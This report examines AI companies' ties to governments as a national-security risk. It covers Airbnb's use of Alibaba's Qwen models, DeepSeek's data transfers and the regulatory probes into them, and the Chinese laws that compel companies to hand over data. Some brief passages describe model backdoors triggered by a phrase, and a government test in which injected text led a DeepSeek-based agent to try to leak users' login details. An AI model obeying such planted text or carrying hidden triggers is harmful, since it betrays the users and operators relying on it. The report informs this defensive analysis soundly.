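# Ties between AI companies and governments as a national-security risk

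## Why does it matter which government an AI company answers to?

Every artificial intelligence company answers to at least one government. A company's home government is that of the country where it is based or from which its owners control it. That government can regulate the company, buy from it, invest in it and prosecute its staff. In some circumstances it can also order the company to hand over data, change a product or stop serving a customer. People and firms abroad who use the company's models are exposed to these powers, usually without any say in how the government uses them. Officials in the United States and China have both warned about using models from the other country, though for rather different reasons.

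The American short-term rental company Airbnb is a useful case because a congressional inquiry made many of the details public. Fortune (2025) reported that Airbnb's customer-service agent, a program that answers guests and hosts, uses 13 AI models from several suppliers. These include OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. Chief executive Brian Chesky said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. A year later, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models were helping Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges each day, and a Qwen model was summarising roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily.

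Alibaba's home government is China's. If that government took an interest in Airbnb's customers, it could in principle do harm in three ways.

The government might obtain the company's data. A customer support conversation can include a name, an address, travel dates and a dispute over money, and a service that handles 80,000 conversations a day handles about 29 million a year.

The government might alter how the company's model behaves. It can impose a content rule, which is a requirement about what a model may or must say, and the developer then trains the model to comply. In a more hostile act, it could have someone plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, such as when the input contains a certain phrase.

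A government might also order a company to withdraw its AI service. Such a cut-off is the bluntest of these harms and the easiest to notice. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Airbnb is much more exposed to some of these harms than to others. It runs its own customised copies of Qwen on servers in the United States, and it told investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Chesky told Lung, in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*, that no Chinese company had access to any Airbnb data and that worried lawmakers did not understand the technology. He seems to be largely right about the data. IANS reported that the House committees that investigated Airbnb accepted that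 hosting on American servers makes it much less likely that customers' data will go directly to China. However, his answer does not address the model's behaviour, since whatever Alibaba trained into Qwen came with the download. As for a cut-off, Airbnb's existing copies would keep working if Alibaba shut down, but Airbnb would not get the next version.

### Models, weights and the firms around them

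A copy in the United States should behave so differently from a service in China because of what a model physically is. A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates, a fragment at a time, what text should follow. It does this using a very large set of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. To train the model, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until its predictions improve.

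After this stage, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a useful one through a further round of training, called post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, score its attempts and adjust the weights again, so that it answers questions, keeps a certain tone and declines certain requests. Post-training also shapes much of how a model handles political subjects, so it is a natural place for a content rule to take effect. A company can also influence what users see without changing the weights, by giving the model standing instructions or putting a filter between the model and the user.

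Answering a question does not change a model's weights, so the model does not store a customer's message unless someone later trains it on that message. Any leak has to come through the software and servers around the model. A reviewer also cannot read weights the way a programmer reads code. No line of the file contains an instruction to avoid a topic, so testers have to learn what a model will do mostly by trying it.

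An AI model has a developer that trains it, a host that runs it, and a deployer that builds it into a product. For Airbnb's support summaries, Alibaba is the developer and Airbnb is both host and deployer. The three roles can also belong to firms in three different countries, in which case three governments may have some power over the same conversation.

A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, so the provider receives the user's inputs. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on machines of their choosing. The same model is often available both ways. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, people could use it through DeepSeek's own free assistant, which DeepSeek hosted. The Cipher Brief noted at the time that they could also use R1 through Microsoft's cloud. The developer was Chinese in both cases, but in the second an American company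 ran the servers. A ban or warning that names only "DeepSeek" doesn't distinguish between these cases, and neither does much of the public argument.

Governments can influence companies through both legal compulsion and state ties. Legal compulsion is a duty, backed by penalties, to hand over data, give assistance, change a product or stop a service when a government requires it. A state tie is any link that gives a government influence over a company: ownership, funding, contracts, Communist Party bodies inside the firm, personnel or regulation. State ties are common, and most are unremarkable. The House Homeland Security Committee lists state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing among the forms of support for leading Chinese developers. An American developer that depends on federal contracts also has a state tie. A tie shows that a government has a way to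 influence a company, but doesn't show whether or how the government has used it.

### Power, willingness and evidence

A claim about an AI company and a government may be that the government has the power to act, that it is willing to use that power, or that there is evidence it has done so. These claims differ in strength, but people often switch between them within a sentence.

Interviews that two former American intelligence officials gave The Cipher Brief soon after R1 appeared show how a claim that the Chinese government could get DeepSeek's data can become a claim that it does. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, said she was "not asserting that DeepSeek is sharing all the data with the government", only that a Chinese company must comply if the government asks. Anyone can check that claim about the government's power against the text of Chinese law. Rick Ledgett,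 a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, went much further, saying that the Chinese government "absolutely" had access to what people typed into DeepSeek. He cited the law that obliges Chinese businesses to support intelligence work, which is a good reason to think the state could get the data, but he gave no instance in which it had. Ledgett may have known more than he could say in public, though readers of the interview can't tell.

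Ledgett also contrasted China with the United States, where, he said, the government cannot compel a company "without going through a lot of legal machinations". This implies that American officials can compel companies too, but only through a legal process. The comparison therefore depends on who must approve an order, who may contest it and how much the public learns about it.

Claims about a government's power over an AI company, its willingness to use that power and its actual use of it need different kinds of support. Statutes and court rulings settle most questions of power. Willingness must be inferred from the government's interests, its past conduct and what it would stand to lose. For example, a government that used a popular AI service to spy on foreigners would risk destroying the foreign business of a company it wants to succeed. Showing that a government has acted requires documents,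 court records, admissions, leaks or technical tests that other people can repeat. A lack of such evidence is hard to interpret because governments keep intelligence demands secret, and a well-run collection programme could leave no more public evidence than no programme at all.

The amount of proof needed depends on the decision. The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", citing possible security and ethical concerns. It did not need to show that any data had reached Chinese intelligence, because the possibility is reason enough for an armed service when other tools exist and a leak could get people killed. A travel company that uses AI to summarise refund requests has less at stake and might reasonably accept the same risk. Anyone who publicly accuses a company of spying needs evidence that it did.

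### The telecoms precedent

American politicians who worry about Chinese models usually cite the case of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. In October 2012, after an 11-month inquiry, the two leading members of the House Intelligence Committee, Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012), warned in *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* that China had the means, opportunity and motive, in other words the power and the willingness, to use telecommunications companies for malicious purposes. The committee advised American businesses to avoid both suppliers. Huawei replied that the committee had "failed to provide clear information or evidence" for its concerns, according to Out-Law's *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims*. The two positions are compatible, because it can be unwise to build a network on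 a supplier that a rival state could direct, even if nobody has caught that supplier doing anything wrong.

Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and it worked. In 2019 Congress passed a law that set up a programme, known as "rip and replace", to pay for its removal. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, against approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms. Carriers initially received only about 39.5 per cent of their approved costs. The FCC borrowed the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury in March 2025 and, it announced (FCC, 2026), repaid the loan in September 2026, helped by an auction of radio spectrum. By mid-June 2026, more than 13 years after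 the warning, smaller carriers had certified complete removal under 53 of 126 applications. Bad weather and shortages of money, parts and labour had delayed the work.

Some of this applies to AI. Chinese models are spreading quickly, and for the same reasons Huawei's radios did. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts their share of global AI workloads at one per cent in late 2024 and 30 per cent at the end of 2025. Lung reported that Chinese companies had developed seven of the ten most-used models in May 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to many models. Such counts are rough, because OpenRouter records only the traffic that passes through it, and firms that download a free model and run it on their own servers don't appear in its data or in any sales figures.

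Companies can come to depend on software as rural carriers did on the equipment on their phone masts, though the evidence so far is mixed. The food delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that it would need about six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It said it could drop most of its other uses almost immediately, whereas no rural carrier could have removed its mast equipment that quickly.

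The comparison fails in more important ways once a model's weights are public. An inspector can find a radio where an engineer bolted it, under its maker's name, but people can copy weights at almost no cost, adapt them and pass them on under another name. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Some derivatives reach customers with no sign of where they came from. Anysphere, an American company, built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to IANS, this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. The House Homeland Security Committee reasonably concludes that tracing models is far harder than locating equipment.

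The freedom to copy a model also reduces its developer's control over it. A network operator commonly relies on its supplier for repairs and software updates, which gives the supplier continuing access to the network. A downloaded model, by contrast, needs no further contact with its developer and can run on a machine with no internet connection. The Chinese military appears to value this arrangement for its own use. IANS describes a military project whose specifications required models from four Chinese developers to work on a network isolated from the internet. Running a copy offline mostly removes the risks that data will flow back to the developer and that the developer will switch the model off, but the model may still have come with slanted or hidden behaviour.

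Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, has argued that openness also addresses much of this problem. In remarks that Lung quotes, he said that where a model came from should matter less if it has the right licence, because a community of users watches over open software and will notice if something is wrong. The Cursor episode gives his argument some support, since an outsider did work out the model's origin. But identifying a model's origin is easier than proving that nobody has hidden anything in it, and people who regularly read open-source code cannot read a model's weights in the same way.

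### Warnings from both capitals

In April 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote to Airbnb that they were examining the use of Chinese models in products that millions of Americans use every day. They were also examining what they called the theft of American capabilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anysphere received a similar letter. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the committees wanted to know about each company's communications with Chinese model providers. The inquiry ended in a House report that November.

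On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for both foreign intelligence and state security at home, warned Chinese users about "AI relay stations" in *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026). These resellers stand between users and the companies that provide models, and offer many Chinese and foreign models through a single connection. They take Chinese forms of payment, often undercut the official price and help users get around access restrictions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially supports users in mainland China, as the South China Morning Post's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) explained. Chinese programmers still want the American models because they are good at writing code.

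The ministry's complaints are surprisingly similar to the American ones. It warned that some relay stations keep what users type and sell it to other model developers as training material, while others charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. It also said that some resellers' services contain backdoors through which criminals can steal passwords or take control of a user's device, though the notice does not allege backdoors in the American models themselves. Some stations, it added, send users' data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose personal information, trade secrets and even state secrets. The ministry advised people to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive details from their inputs and change their access keys regularly. It also listed unexplained account suspensions as a sign of trouble.

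TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* suggested that many might see the warning as tit for tat for American restrictions. The warning's text only modestly supports that reading. It accuses neither Anthropic nor OpenAI of anything, never mentions the US government, and does not specify who might read data that leaves China. The dangers it describes would exist even if the two countries were on excellent terms. TechRadar cites research by Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found resellers offering Claude at as little as a tenth of the official price, with the help of bulk-registered accounts and stolen credit card details. Sending trade secrets through such a business is unwise, whichever government the model's developer answers to.

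American officials also object to this trade, but they are worried about what Chinese users get through the relay stations, while the ministry in Beijing fears what those users may send out. In April 2026 the White House warned that Chinese entities were using networks of intermediary accounts to access advanced American models on a large scale, the South China Morning Post reported.

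## What can a government reach when someone uses an AI model?

A government can get only the information from an AI company that the company already holds or could start recording. For most services, that is much more than the words a user typed.

### What an AI service holds

A provider receives the user's prompts and any files, photographs or voice recordings, and it produces the answers, so it has both sides of the conversation. It also has account details, such as an email address or a payment card, and technical data about the connection. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) used DeepSeek's own website to list the user data the company handles, including chat histories, uploaded files and information about users' locations, devices and networks. Many assistants also have a memory, which stores notes about the user and feeds them into later conversations. A note that someone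 is pregnant or looking for a new job can outlast the chat it came from.

Agents may also hold credentials for other systems. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it do things such as send an email or change a booking. To do this, it needs a password or an access token, a string of characters that another service accepts in place of a password. Anyone who obtains a valid token can usually do whatever the agent could do. If an AI company stores the token for a customer's mailbox, a government with access to the AI company's systems might be able to read the customer's mail even if a different company holds it in a different country, at least until the customer cancels the token.

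Chats can reveal more than search logs, because a search is typically a few words long and an outsider has to guess why someone typed it. A person who searches for "non-compete clause" might be a lawyer, a student or an employee about to leave. Someone who asks a chatbot about the same clause may well paste in the contract, name the employer and say when they plan to resign. Chats also contain more about people who never chose to use the service. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch data-protection authority, warned in February 2025 that people who upload other people's information to DeepSeek may send it to China without those people's knowledge (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*). In customer support, the company normally chooses the model and the customer supplies the personal details.

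The longer a provider keeps its records, the more it may have to hand over. If a demand arrives on 1 July, a provider that erases chats after 30 days will have none from before June, while one that keeps them until the customer closes the account could have several years of conversations. A court can also order a provider to keep records it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve such chat logs in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, and the duty lasted until that September.

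Training can create another copy of a conversation, and deleting the original chat doesn't necessarily delete the copy in the training set. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek used people's prompts to develop its models and at first gave them no way to refuse, according to Christakis and Raj. DeepSeek added an opt-out in March 2025.

### One message, four routes

Suppose a guest writes to a Spanish holiday-rental firm to cancel a stay because of an operation, and attaches a doctor's letter. The firm has chosen one of DeepSeek's open-weight models to summarise the message for its staff, and it could use the model in four ways. An employee could paste the message and letter into DeepSeek's app. The firm's programmers could connect its support software to DeepSeek's paid interface, so that the software sends the text to DeepSeek. The firm could also rent the model from an American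 cloud company that runs it in Ireland, or download the weights and run the model on its own servers in Spain.

| Route | Who receives the text | Governments with power over the recipient | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek, and any company it shares data with | China | The message, letter and summary, plus the employee's account and device data, for as long as DeepSeek keeps them |
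| DeepSeek's paid interface | DeepSeek, and any company it shares data with | China | The message, letter and summary, plus the firm's account data, but usually nothing about the employee's device |
| Same weights, run by an American host in Ireland | The host | United States and Ireland | The text during processing, and any logs the host keeps |
| Same weights, on the firm's own servers in Spain | The firm alone | Spain | The firm's own logs, and anything that faulty or hostile software sends out |

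The firm has the guest's original message in its files whichever route it picks, so the Spanish authorities can always ask the firm for it. The choice of route determines which other governments could also seek access.

Moving from DeepSeek's app to its paid interface changes little. The Spanish firm may get a contract that promises shorter retention or no training on its data, but its text still goes to DeepSeek, and the contract doesn't release DeepSeek from its duties under Chinese law. More changes when someone other than the developer runs the model, as Airbnb does with Qwen. Christakis argues in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that self-hosting ends the prompts' exposure to Chinese disclosure laws. Using an American host also keeps the text away from DeepSeek, but it exposes the text to US government demands, since American law can require a company to produce data that it stores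 abroad.

A firm that runs the weights itself still has to check the software around them. Christakis cites a warning from the security company HiddenLayer that DeepSeek's official model configuration required users to turn on a setting that lets a download run its own code. Another security company, Protect AI, found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights but did find unsafe adapted versions, some of which could run arbitrary code when loaded.

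Agents can leak data from a private server too. In tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in October 2025, malicious text caused an agent built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model to try to send out users' login details in 37 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 4 per cent for the leading American models tested. The stolen details would go to whoever wrote the malicious text, who need not have any connection with China. Disconnecting the server from the internet blocks most of these leaks but makes an agent much less useful.

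American officials have chosen not to rely on such distinctions. In an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public that October, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology, although agencies can request exceptions. It would be hard to justify removing a product that an American company hosts entirely in the United States if the only worry were data reaching China. The order makes more sense if officials also distrust how the model behaves, or doubt that agencies can work out where each product sends data.

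That second doubt would be reasonable, because the table assumes that each recipient either keeps the text to itself or discloses who else receives it. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that seven Chinese AI companies had been passing their customers' requests to Claude to collect its answers. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the alleged traffic at roughly 190 million exchanges and reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot forwarded requests without telling its users. If so, those users were unknowingly sending text to an American company as well as a Chinese one.

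The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reportedly summoned all seven companies and opened an investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic. As of 22 September, it had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

### What investigators found at DeepSeek

In the 22 December 2025 version of its privacy policy, DeepSeek tells users worldwide that it collects, processes and stores their personal data in China. It has been less open about who else receives the data.

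South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission has the best evidence on this, because its investigators checked where DeepSeek's app was sending data as well as what the company had written. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, they detected the app silently contacting servers belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores on 15 February 2025, a month after entering the market, though existing users could keep using it.

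In preliminary findings published on 24 April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to several companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent. One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, had received the text of users' prompts along with information about their devices, networks and apps. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it needed the transfers for security and to improve the service, and that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance. The commission answered that neither purpose required whole prompts, which DeepSeek had stopped sending on 10 April.

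Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) adds that the commission recommended immediately deleting the prompts sent to Volcano Engine. DeepSeek resumed downloads on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them only in part. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. Outsiders still have no easy way to check that every copy of the prompts has been deleted.

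The Korean inquiry also showed that a privacy policy may not accurately describe what a company does. DeepSeek's policy reserved the right to collect "keystroke patterns and rhythms", and American politicians often repeat the claim that DeepSeek records how people type. The company told the commission that it had drafted this wording before deciding what to collect, and that it had never gathered such data. The policy may therefore have overstated what DeepSeek collected, and it did not mention the transfers to Volcano Engine.

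Italy had acted earlier and on less evidence. The *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), an emergency order from the Garante, the national data-protection authority, barred DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. The authority treated storage in China as a breach of the duty to keep data secure. Its evidence for the storage was DeepSeek's privacy policy, and it reported no tests of the app's traffic. DeepSeek had told the authority that European law did not apply to the company. The order was still in force a year later, but Il Sole 24 Ore explained that Italian law did not require internet providers to block a service on privacy grounds, although it did require them to block illegal betting sites.

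In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them, or withdraw its apps. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies declined to remove it. Kamp also relied on DeepSeek's description of its data processing, and found that the company had not shown that Germans' data was protected in China to a standard equivalent to the European Union's.

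Christakis thinks Kamp relied on the wrong part of the law. The European rules on transfers apply when one organisation passes personal data to another outside the EU. When a person in Berlin types into DeepSeek's app, the text goes straight from their phone to the Chinese company, and official European guidance says such direct collection isn't a transfer. On this view, DeepSeek still has to meet the law's other requirements, including the security duty that the Italian authority invoked. The objection seems sound for the basic chatbot, but it is weaker where DeepSeek passes prompts to a separate company, as it did with Volcano Engine.

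### Has the Chinese state seen any of it?

The closest reported link to the Chinese state is on DeepSeek's website. In an article carried by Fortune (2025) on 5 February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the login page contained heavily disguised code with links to computer systems owned by China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company barred from operating in the United States. Feroot, a Canadian security company, found the code, and a second group of experts confirmed it was there. Neither group saw data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but they couldn't rule out that it happened for some users.

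In *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom*, Feroot Security concluded only that some part of DeepSeek's account creation or login may involve China Mobile. There could be ordinary reasons for this, since phone companies can help websites confirm that a user owns a given phone number, and many sites disguise their login code to frustrate automated attacks. These reasons don't make the link harmless, but they make it weaker evidence of spying than it first appears.

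On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) went further, announcing that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data to the PRC" through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which the US Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company. The committee also called the app and website a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering, but conceded in the same report that the extent of data transmission remained unconfirmed. DeepSeek's storage of user data in China is well established, but the committee cited no case in which an intelligence service had obtained a user's conversation.

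*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues from China's power to obtain user data that it uses that power, much as Rick Ledgett did. The paper cites the storage of data in China and the legal duty to help the intelligence services, and calls DeepSeek the latest tool in China's "cyber espionage toolkit". Beyond the China Mobile code, its evidence of use is a security company's finding of undisclosed transmissions to "state-linked entities". China's main phone carriers are all state-owned and could be described that way, so a good deal of innocent traffic would fit the phrase too.

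After the Korean findings, China's Foreign Ministry said that it had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally and never would, in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This does not resolve the main worry, because a demand made under Chinese law would be legal in China. Christakis notes that DeepSeek has not explained what access the Chinese authorities might have.

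The public record shows that DeepSeek stored foreigners' data in China and sent Korean users' prompts to another Chinese company without telling those users. It doesn't show that Chinese officials read any of it. Someone may still reasonably decide not to paste a doctor's letter into the app because of the storage and sharing alone.

### How far technical protections go

Providers commonly tell customers that they encrypt data, and they usually do, both in transit and at rest. Encryption in transit scrambles text on its way to the provider, so that a network operator can't read it. Encryption at rest scrambles the stored copy, so that someone who steals a disk gets nothing useful. The provider normally holds the keys in both cases, so a government that can compel the provider can require it to unlock the data.

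DeepSeek has struggled with basic data security. The House committee reported that the app sent much of its data without meaningful protection. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet, with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys. Any intelligence service that found it could have read those chats without asking DeepSeek.

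Messaging apps such as Signal offer stronger protection through end-to-end encryption. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company carries text it can't read. A chatbot can't simply copy this design, because its provider is the recipient. The model calculates its answer from the user's words, so the machine running it normally needs them in readable form. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it remains far too slow for everyday use with large models.

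Some providers offer business customers zero retention, a promise to discard prompts and answers once the model has responded. If the provider keeps its promise, it has no past conversations to hand over when a government demands them. For this reason, the 2025 preservation order did not cover OpenAI customers with such agreements. A government with the necessary powers could still order the provider to start recording a particular customer. Providers may also make exceptions, for instance for text that their systems flag as abuse, and customers have little means of checking that deletion happens.

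With customer-held keys, the provider stores encrypted records and the customer controls the key that unlocks them. A government that seizes the records has to go to the customer to read them, so the customer at least learns of the demand. But the provider's systems still need readable text to summarise a new message, so the key protects stored records much better than live conversations.

Confidential computing tries to protect the live conversation as well. The model runs in an area of memory that the processor isolates and encrypts, so the company operating the server can't ordinarily see inside. Before sending a message, the customer's software requests a signed statement from the chip that identifies the program inside, a step called attestation. If a government had ordered the host to add a program that copied every message, the statement would no longer match the expected program,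 and the customer's software could refuse to send.

This works only if the customer's software checks the statement and somebody trustworthy has inspected the approved program, since an approved program could keep logs. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which has its own home government. Researchers with physical access to servers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, and a state that can enter a data centre might do the same. The host can still see which customer connected, when, and roughly how much text it sent.

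## What can Chinese law make an AI company do?

Chinese law can require an AI company to hand over data, give technical help to the police and the intelligence services, and report flaws in its software to a ministry within two days. A company that learns of intelligence work must keep it secret. An official who wanted one user's chats would probably find other statutes more useful than article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, the short, vague provision to which foreign critics usually trace these powers.

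### Who can ask, and for what

Five sets of rules matter most to an AI company. The largest fine for withholding data, 500,000 yuan, is worth about $71,500.

| Rule | Who may ask | For what | Approval | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, articles 14 and 16 | State security, police intelligence and military intelligence | "Necessary" help; files and other materials | None stated for help; unspecified approval for access to files | For obstruction: a warning, up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution |
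| Data Security Law, article 35 | Police and state security | Data for national security or a criminal investigation | "Strict approval formalities" | 50,000–500,000 yuan, plus 10,000–100,000 for responsible staff |
| Cybersecurity Law, article 30 | Police and state security | Technical support and assistance | None stated | The same fines, if the company ignores an order to comply or the case is serious |
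| Counter-Espionage Law, articles 26 and 32 | State security | Files, data and evidence about espionage | Head of a state security office at city level or above | The Data Security Law's fines for withholding data |
| Rules on software vulnerabilities (2021) | The industry ministry, which need not ask | Details of flaws in the company's products | None, because the duty is automatic | 50,000–500,000 yuan if the company ignores an order to comply; up to 10 million after exceptionally severe consequences |

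Suppose the Chinese police wanted the doctor's letter that an employee of the Spanish holiday-rental firm had pasted into DeepSeek's app. Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) would be the obvious tool. The police would have to complete "strict approval formalities", and DeepSeek would then have to cooperate. The article doesn't specify who gives the approval or mention a judge.

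Chinese law makes it much harder for a foreign court than for the Chinese police to get data from a company in China. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese authorities' permission. If the consequences are serious, a company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence. A company that refuses to give data to the Chinese police can be fined at most 500,000 yuan, and doesn't risk its licence under that law. Nigel Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argued that this imbalance is deliberate, with companies required to classify data, protect it and keep it in China while the state's own access remains almost unrestricted.

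The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) gives intelligence agencies wider but less precise powers. Article 14 lets them require organisations and citizens to provide necessary support, assistance and cooperation. Article 16 lets their officers question people and examine or take files, once they have approval and show their credentials. Article 17 lets the agencies use or requisition an organisation's buildings and communications equipment, and install equipment of their own, provided they restore everything afterwards and pay for it. This could plausibly include using a room in an AI company's data centre.

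The Cybersecurity Law's duty of technical support was in article 28 until amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, and is now in article 30. It applies to "network operators", a term that includes anyone who provides a service over a network, and so any company with a chatbot. The penalty is in article 70, which is missing from the English translation by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, includes the article in Japanese.

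The law doesn't define technical support. It might mean explaining how a database works, searching it for a name, or copying one customer's messages as they are sent. The same law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, so a Chinese provider can't lawfully promise to keep no records, although the logs need not contain the text of a chat. It also bans companies from installing malicious programs in their products. None of the statutes in the table mentions backdoors, and a company ordered to plant one could cite that ban, though it is hard to know how much this would help.

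State security officers have another way to demand information if they can describe the matter as espionage. The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) widened the definition from state secrets and intelligence to any "document, data, material or article" related to national security. A chat about the output of a Chinese chip factory might qualify. People and organisations must answer truthfully when officers investigate. China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020) describes the same duty in the 2014 version of the law, so the 2023 revision mainly expanded what officers can investigate.

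The two-day deadline for reporting flaws comes from rules that three Chinese agencies issued in July 2021. A company that learns of a security vulnerability in its own product, meaning a mistake that an attacker can use to break in, must send the details to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which shares them with the police and the national cyber-emergency centre. A vulnerability is most valuable before the maker has repaired it, and the deadline will often expire before a repair is ready. For an AI company, the flaw might be in its app, in the software that runs its models or in an agent's connection to a customer's mailbox. The rules date from before ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether they also cover a weakness in a model itself, such as a prompt that defeats its safeguards.

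In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component used across much of the internet. The engineer told the foundation that maintains Log4j, as security researchers normally would, but the company didn't promptly tell the ministry, which suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The punishment was mild, but it showed other Chinese technology companies that they were expected to inform the ministry. Microsoft suggested in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the reporting rules probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from timing, and nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a company's report.

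A company has few legal ways to resist any of these demands. Under article 27 of the National Intelligence Law, it can complain that officers exceeded their powers, and the authority that receives the complaint must investigate and report back. Article 31 provides for punishing officers who abuse their position or leak trade secrets or personal information. But the law doesn't suspend the demand while a complaint is pending or refer the complaint to a court. The fines are trivial for a company of Alibaba's size, so its managers would worry more about fifteen days in detention.

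### New law in 2026

The January amendments changed little about the government's access to data. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a new article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to better ethical norms and closer safety supervision, but it creates no new duty to hand anything over. The fines changed more. The amending decision, in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), links the failure to fix or report a flaw to the law's heaviest penalties, including the 10 million yuan fine in the table. A company that fails to fix or report a serious vulnerability now risks twenty times the fine for turning away a state security officer.

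The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has drafted a Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law that would go further. Human Rights Watch's *China cybercrime bill entrenches censorship surveillance* (2026) warns that it would require internet companies to monitor their users constantly and report problems, including AI-generated "rumours", to the police. Article 51 would require them to provide technical assistance and decryption. Chinese counter-terrorism law already requires decryption in terrorism cases, so the bill would extend an existing power to ordinary cybercrime. Youlun Nie's *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (2026) argues that the bill would also bring the discovery of software vulnerabilities under state control.

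Article 2 of the draft cybercrime law would extend it to Chinese citizens abroad, and to foreign organisations that serve users inside China, if they break the law and harm Chinese interests (Chinese text in NPC Observer's *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, 2026). An American AI company with Chinese customers could be covered. The legislature had not enacted the bill as of June 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China*, and it had been a backup item on the annual legislative plan every year from 2021 to 2025.

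### The argument over article 7

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, took this to mean that the Communist Party was ordering Chinese people and firms to steal other countries' secrets. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017), written soon after the law passed, was more careful, warning of "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations and of a shift from defence to offence. Cory calls article 7 a standing duty to cooperate, which exists even when no agency is using it.

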